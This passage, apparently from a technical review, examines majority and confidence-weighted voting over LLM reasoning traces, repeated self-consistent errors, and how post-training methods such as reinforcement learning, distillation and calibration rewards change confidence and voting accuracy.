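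But reasoning also made the model right more often. Voting did worse on questions where fewer than half the traces were right, but the share of such questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten combinations.

On MATH-500, a vote of eight traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy over a single trace by 1.6 points with reasoning on and by 5.0 points with it off. The model had only 5.2 points left to gain with reasoning on, compared with 15.6 with it off, so the vote closed nearly the same share of the gap to a perfect score, 31% with reasoning on and 32% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the shares were 29% and 30%. The shares differed more on the other four test sets, where voting closed 16% of the gap for the study's four reasoning models and 9% for the four without reasoning.

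Confidence weighting has less room to improve on majority voting when reasoning is on. With reasoning on, fewer than half of Qwen3-8B's traces were right on 17 MATH-500 questions, compared with 57 questions with reasoning off. On those 17, the wrong votes were also more likely to be for a single answer.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's greedy answer all have the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions with short answers. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

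Tan and colleagues also tested how well confidence scores detect such errors. For each of four models, they built one test set in which every wrong answer was a repeated error and another of the same size in which none was. The AUROCs below are averages over the four models and two sources of questions:

| Score | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
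| P(True) | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.807 | 0.909 |
| Probe with a second model's hidden states added | 0.864 | 0.937 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers, so it essentially measures agreement. It did best among the untrained scores on ordinary errors but fell below chance on repeated ones. The other scores don't depend on agreement, but they all did worse on repeated errors too.

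Even perfect detection couldn't correct the vote here, because none of the traces has the right answer, but it could help someone decide when to try a different model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

This is why Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and combined probes on both models' hidden states. Part of the improvement comes from using a larger second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879.

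### High agreement on GPQA-Diamond

Repeated errors are also common on questions that need more reasoning. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples from three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and sampled each GPQA-Diamond or AIME question 50 times.

For the largest model, GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer in 77% of the GPQA-Diamond results. The vote was right in only 52% of those results, compared with 48% overall, so high agreement was little reason to trust it. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose vote was right 64% of the time when agreement was high and 52% overall.

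Many of these errors didn't depend on the prompt. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions tested, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement for every participant who ran the question. Some of those may be errors in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabeled.

The participants also didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions and 20 samples each, and again found more agreement without more accuracy. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 63%, but each model's vote was right 48% of the time.

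On multiple-choice questions, traces may agree on a letter partly because of its position in the list. Ding tested this by shuffling the options of 48 questions into two new orders. GPT-4.1 mini's voted accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini's vote chose the same option text in every order on 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did so on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

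A dislike of option D can't explain the drop in accuracy, though. Each letter was correct for 12 of the 48 questions in the original order, so random reordering shouldn't make such a bias more costly on average. Memorized answers or chance could explain the drop, and with so few questions the confidence intervals overlap. The instability matters more for voting. If the options keep the same order in every trace, an error caused by that order can repeat in all of them. Shuffling the options separately for each trace would at least scatter such errors.

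A second model may help less on these questions than Tan and colleagues' results suggest. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. Each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions. GPQA questions also have only three wrong options, all meant to be plausible, so two models can share an error much more easily than on an open-ended trivia question.

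### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Bahuguna drew 64 traces for each GPQA-Diamond question and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-trace vote with that of a single trace. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

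Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose there are five questions. On three of them, 20% of traces are right and one wrong answer is more common than the right one. On the other two, 55% of traces are right. With enough traces, voting lowers accuracy to 0% on the first three questions and raises it to 100% on the other two, so average accuracy rises from 34% to 40%.

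Voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. When a wrong answer is the most common, voting loses at most the question's single-trace accuracy, which is then below 50%. With four options, a correct answer can lead with just over a quarter of the traces, so voting can add almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

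The percentage of questions harmed also overstates the damage. A question whose accuracy falls from 2% to 0% counts as harmed, although the model already got it wrong almost every time. Llama-3-8B's single-trace accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Someone who knew which questions voting would harm could use a single trace for those. Bahuguna tested whether agreement could decide how many traces to use. If at least 75% of the first eight traces agreed, the procedure returned their answer, and otherwise it held the full vote. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen, almost the same as always using 64 traces. Agreement was a poor guide to whether the vote was right, as it was for GPT-4.1. When at least three quarters of all traces agreed, Qwen's vote was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, slightly lower than on the questions where Llama's traces agreed least.

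Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can still be very consistent. In work by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Bahuguna, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% came with at least 80% agreement when the researchers varied the input without changing its meaning.

The probability of the answer token doesn't identify the traces worth keeping either. About 76% of Qwen's traces that disagreed with the most common answer favored their own answer by a margin of more than 10 nats, compared with about 78% of all traces, so dissenting traces were nearly as certain as the rest. (The comparison is rough because the 76% comes from a subset of the questions.)

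The margin seems useful when traces are pooled across questions, but not when they are compared within the same question. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct traces and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats. Within the same question, correct traces exceeded 10 nats less often than wrong ones by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.0 points less to 2.2 points more.

### Does confidence measure commitment to an answer?

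Bahuguna and Althoubi both interpret the answer token's probability as a sign of commitment to an answer, not of correctness. If this also applies to confidence near the end of the reasoning, a shared wrong answer would score about as high as a correct one. That could help explain why each strict DeepConf filter in the published tables did worse than majority voting for some models and test sets.

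Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this idea on the confidence that models state in words. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Across eight models, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

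Some difference is expected, because a model's rating and its later choice both come from the same model, while correctness depends on facts the model may lack. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that could be explained by the answer's log-probability. In the four models tested without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice to abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

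Hidden states showed a similar pattern. Immediately after Google's Gemma 4 31B answered, one probe predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. These results support the commitment interpretation for ratings in words and are a reason to check what a hidden-state probe has learned.

The log-probabilities are evidence against extending it to token scores. Without reasoning, the log-probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 and predicted abstention about equally well. Kumaran also stopped two reasoning models 95% of the way through their traces, asked for their current answer and recorded its log-probability. This predicted correctness less well, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 on two test sets, but across all the reasoning results with log-probabilities, it predicted abstention no better than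 correctness.

Models also don't always commit early. On SuperGPQA, a harder test set, Gemini 3 Flash often hadn't settled on an answer 95% of the way through its reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that in 33.8% of a small vision-language model's errors, the final wrong option already led halfway through the reasoning and stayed in the lead. In the other two thirds, the model settled on the wrong option later.

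Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used token probabilities to look for a point where a model commits to a wrong path. They trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from token uncertainty in the first part of a trace, using cutoffs between 128 and 2,048 tokens, and compared them with classifiers that used the whole trace. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set, some early part predicted failure better than the whole trace, which they take as a sign of such a commitment. They found no such point in the other nine.

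This is weak evidence for early commitment. Thoria and colleagues point out that the early part did better in all 14 cases because they had used that result to put the cases in the early-commitment group. Choosing the best of several cutoffs also favors the early part. The pooled advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three newer models on GPQA-Diamond, agreement among 15 traces predicted failure much better than token uncertainty in one trace, scoring about 0.78 compared with 0.42 on the same scale. Adding token uncertainty to agreement improved the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but the intervals included zero.

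Kumaran's AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so they can't show whether late confidence helps to choose between traces for the same question. Iwase and colleagues' within-question results are more relevant. DeepConf's tail score was better than chance on average for four of their five reasoning models, so confidence near the end of a trace carried some information about correctness. Commitment alone doesn't explain Ministral3-14B's reversed scores, because equally committed correct and wrong traces would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

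## The same base model after different post-training

Confidence scores have worked well on some models and badly on others, but those models differ in size, family and training data, so it is hard to tell why. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, isolated one possible cause, post-training, which is any training after the initial text prediction stage. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Filtering by confidence then helped one copy and hurt the other two.

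### Three ways to train on the same problems

For supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues had a larger reasoning model write solutions and kept only those with the right final answer. They then trained the small model to predict each next token of these solutions.

During reinforcement learning, the small model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. GRPO then made right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

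On-policy distillation also starts from the small model's own attempts, but it doesn't check whether their answers are correct. At each token, training moves the small model's next-token probabilities towards the larger model's.

Li and colleagues then held votes with 256 traces per problem. They scored each trace by DeepConf's mean token confidence and kept the top 10%, or about 26 traces. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five repetitions:

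| Model | Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Majority vote | 20.0 | 18.7 | 65.0 | 81.1 | 46.2 |
| Original | Top 10% | 23.3 | 17.3 | 64.0 | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 30.0 | 29.3 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 57.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Top 10% | 36.7 | 40.7 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 62.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Majority vote | 33.3 | 33.3 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 59.8 |
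| Fine-tuning | Top 10% | 28.7 | 31.3 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 54.4 |
| Distillation | Majority vote | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 58.5 |
| Distillation | Top 10% | 22.0 | 27.3 | 79.0 | 85.8 | 53.5 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest majority-vote accuracy of the three and the highest accuracy after filtering. Its largest gain, on AIME 2025, was between three and four more problems solved. MATH-500 gives firmer evidence because it has 500 questions. On that benchmark, filtering raised the number of correct answers by about 17 for the reinforcement-learning model, but lowered it by 11 for the fine-tuned model and 16 for the distilled model.

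The experiment has only one training run per method. Repeating the votes five times doesn't show whether a second training run of the same method would give the same result.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions does not always make filtering harmful. DeepSeek-8B learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and it gained by far the most from DeepConf's filter. Li and colleagues note that their results cover only one starting model and only mathematics.

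### How confidence develops along a trace

Li and colleagues plotted average token confidence for right and wrong traces on AIME 2024, from the start of the trace to the end.

- After fine-tuning, right traces had higher confidence through most of the trace, and the gap widened sharply near the answer. But when they averaged confidence over whole traces, the two groups overlapped heavily.
- After reinforcement learning, right and wrong traces looked the same at first and then separated quickly.
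- After distillation, right traces started with higher confidence, but the curves crossed, and wrong traces finished with higher confidence.

These curves pool traces from different problems, so a gap may partly reflect difficulty.

In a separate, direct test of problem difficulty, Li and colleagues checked whether each model's confidence in its first token, before any reasoning, predicted which problems the majority vote would solve. The average AUROC was 0.644 after distillation, 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after fine-tuning and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning thus had the lowest AUROC, and it also gained the most from filtering.

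The crossing curves suggest that confidence after distillation points the wrong way, but other numbers in the paper complicate this. The next table compares the average accuracy of a single trace with that of the most confident trace. (The single-trace figures come from the paper's early-stopping test at its full token budget. They appear to be averages over traces because they are far below the voted accuracies.)

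| Model | Test set | Average trace | Most confident trace | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 33.3 |
| Distillation | AIME 2024 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Distillation | AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 30.0 |

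The most confident trace beat the average trace every time, even after distillation. Part of the difference may come from traces without a readable answer, which count as wrong in the average. Still, the confidence scores were probably somewhat informative within questions after fine-tuning and distillation, rather than reversed (higher for wrong answers). They were probably not informative enough to make up for discarding 90% of the votes, especially if the confident traces for a problem shared a wrong answer.

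The early-stopping results fit this explanation. For the fine-tuned model on AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence traces until only 30% of the token budget remained raised the average accuracy of the surviving traces from 18.8% to 26.9%, which is still below the accuracy of the full majority vote.

### A score that uses only part of the trace

Because confidence was informative at different points in different models, Li and colleagues proposed PosConf, a position-aware score:

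$$\text{PosConf}=\frac{\sum_i u_i\,C_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the confidence at token i, and $u_i$ is a weight that depends on the token's relative position in the trace. PosConf uses the last 40% of the trace after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the first 60% after distillation. If a trace averages 15 over its first 60% and 18 over the rest, its ordinary mean is 16.2. PosConf scores it 18 when using the last 40% and 15 when using the first 60%.

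The paper's headline gain of 6.1 points over majority voting comes from the reinforcement-learning model, with a filter that keeps the top 5% of traces by PosConf. This setup averaged 63.5% accuracy. Most of the gain comes from filtering, since the ordinary mean with a 10% filter reached 62.8%. With a 10% filter, PosConf raised the distilled model's accuracy from 53.5% to 55.0% and the fine-tuned model's from 54.4% to 54.5%, but both stayed well below their majority-vote accuracy.

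Li and colleagues chose the intervals by looking at AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets. This doesn't seem to have inflated the headline gain, which rises to 6.9 points when AIME 2024 is excluded. On AIME 2024, PosConf scored 34.0%, slightly worse than the 36.7% for the ordinary mean with the same 5% filter.

The choice of highlighted result is a bigger concern. AIME 2025 accounts for 60% of the headline gain, and its 14.7-point gain equals between four and five problems. On MATH-500, PosConf with the 5% filter got about four more questions right than the ordinary mean with the 10% filter.

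*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* instead adjusts a trace's vote according to how much its confidence rises from start to end. The best strength for this adjustment also differed between models. For Li and colleagues' distilled model, a bonus for rising confidence would probably favor wrong traces, because the wrong traces' confidence rose from below that of the right traces to above it. Anyone using either method on a new model would need some graded traces to choose the settings.

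### Evidence that post-training breeds overconfidence

Other researchers have found that post-training makes models too sure of wrong answers, which seems to conflict with the gains from confidence filtering after reinforcement learning.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, compared the probability of each wrong trace before and after reinforcement learning:

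$$c_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability the trained model gives to trace $y_i$ for question $x$, and the denominator is the probability the starting model gives it. A positive value means that training made a wrong trace more likely. As Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a substantial fraction of wrong traces became much more likely. They attribute this to GRPO penalizing all wrong attempts at a problem equally.

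Their remedy multiplies the penalty by $1+\log(1+e^{c_i})$. A wrong trace with $c_i=2$ gets 3.1 times the usual penalty, and one with $c_i=-3$ gets 1.05 times. In training, they first divide $c_i$ by the trace's length. On MATH-500, this raised the chance that at least one of 32 traces is right from 91.3% to 94.3%, compared with 93.5% before any reinforcement learning. Single-trace accuracy rose only from 73.4% to 74.2%. Xu and colleagues don't report voting accuracy. Having at least one right trace for more questions raises the maximum accuracy voting could reach, but the voting rule still has to select the right answer.

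When wrong traces become more likely, they appear more often, which can make even an unweighted vote less accurate. But the study doesn't compare them with correct traces, whose probability may have risen more.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points of error.

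They also showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Such a bias is bad for calibration but may be harmless in a vote. If it adds the same amount to every trace's score, CISC's softmax weights don't change, and weights taken directly from the scores become only slightly more equal.

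Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors on 22,267 trivia questions, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of models, post-training multiplied these errors by between 10 and 35. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. (Another table in the paper gives 92 and 924 for the same model, so the size of the increase is uncertain.)

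Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 1,885 to 5,140 for Qwen3-8B. Based on the first pair of figures, the share of the model's confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3% to 26%, though most were still right.

Huang and colleagues also followed one version of Llama-3.1-8B through its training stages. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, to 621 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 852 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their share of all confident answers rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and then 13%, so most of the decline in the reliability of confident answers came before reinforcement learning.

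Voting would correct few of these errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and post-trained models kept giving the same wrong answer for 68.4% of their errors.

A model can become more confident and less overconfident at the same time. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the correct solution. The model learns to imitate the copy's certainty without having the information that justifies it. After one such method, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. The gap shrank in all eight comparisons in the paper's table, although the paper presents this kind of training as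 a cause of severe overconfidence.

### Overconfident models can still rank their traces well

The conflict mostly disappears once we separate calibration across questions from ranking within a question. Suppose 40% of the traces for a question are right, and post-training raises the confidence of right traces to 0.98 and that of wrong ones to 0.90. The average confidence is then 0.93, more than twice the accuracy, but a filter that keeps the most confident 10% of traces would keep only right ones.

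None of these four overconfidence studies tests whether a correct trace scores higher than an incorrect one for the same question. Huang and colleagues' main comparison couldn't test this because it has only one answer per question. Li and colleagues averaged token confidence over long mathematical arguments, while most of the overconfidence results concern short answers or the model's rating of an answer.

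Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the model's stated confidence during training with the share of its own attempts at the question that were right. This greatly reduced overconfidence in most of their comparisons. But every trace for a question has the same target, so a model that learned it perfectly would give all its traces for that question equal weight, making weighted voting the same as majority voting.

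Post-training doesn't guarantee good ranking either. Token scores were reversed for Ministral3-14B, and the coefficient of Qwen3-8B's answer-token probability in Althoubi's formula became negative when reasoning was turned on.

### Training a model to give better vote weights

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q after each answer. Their calibration reward, RLCR, is

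$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81. With 50% confidence, the values are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is $p^2$. The model therefore earns the most expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. It has no incentive to give answers that are certain to be wrong just to be well calibrated.

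On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, RLCR reduced calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 with standard reinforcement learning. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with standard reinforcement learning. But the standard model's answer-token probability ranked correct answers above incorrect ones across questions better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.69, even though its calibration error was 0.36.

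Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, reward a gap in confidence instead of a match with accuracy. They cut each trace at several points, make the model answer immediately, and repeat this four times per cut. A cut counts as promising if at least half of these answers are right. A probe estimates the chance of success from the hidden state at each cut, and the reward is

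$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+\lambda\left(\bar C_{+}-\bar C_{-}\right)$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 or −1 depending on the final answer, $\bar C_{+}$ and $\bar C_{-}$ are the probe's average confidence at promising and unpromising cuts, and λ is 0.1. If these averages are 0.75 and 0.40, the trace's reward increases by 0.035.

This margin compares points within one trace, whereas a vote compares different traces. The two are indirectly linked because a missing group counts as zero. A trace with only promising cuts therefore receives a higher reward when the probe's confidence is high, and a trace with only unpromising cuts receives a higher reward when that confidence is low.

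Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the margin reward, with standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) and with RLCR, using the same data. The accuracies below are averages over their benchmarks, in percent, with at most 8,000 tokens per trace:

| Training | Single trace | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin reward | 62.7 | 73.3 | 74.8 | +1.5 |
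| Standard reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 | +0.4 |
| Calibration reward (RLCR) | 58.9 | 68.3 | 67.5 | −0.8 |

The margin-trained model was 1.4 points more accurate than the standard model with majority voting and 2.5 points more accurate with weighted voting, so weighting widened the gap by 1.1 points. The three methods differed most on AIME and OlympiadBench, where traces disagree more often.

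The loss under RLCR contrasts with Damani and colleagues' report that weighting votes by the RLCR model's confidence improved accuracy, though the two papers used different starting models. In Wang and colleagues' version, the ratings were very coarse, with a median of 0.01 and a smaller cluster around 0.5. They describe such weights as nearly uninformative, but a trace rated 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one rated 0.01, so a few traces could decide the vote, as they did when Wang, Wei and colleagues used raw sequence probabilities in 2022.

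The comparison also favors the margin reward in other ways. Voting with the margin-reward model and the standard model uses a probe's output, while voting with RLCR uses a number that the model writes. The margin method's probe was trained alongside the model for 600 steps, but the standard model's probe was trained afterwards on attempts at only 80 problems.

Tie-breaking may also account for part of the gain. The standard evaluation used 32 traces per problem on AIME but only four on the other benchmarks. If the votes used the same traces, many would have ended in ties.

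Wang and colleagues ran a closer comparison in which every variant had the same kind of probe. One variant kept the intermediate cuts but replaced the margin with a penalty like RLCR's. Its calibration error on AIME 2024 was 0.064, against 0.061 for the margin reward. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, 0.171 against 0.123. They don't report voting results for this variant, so it is unclear how much of the 1.5-point gain depends on the margin and how much would have come from any reward applied at intermediate points.
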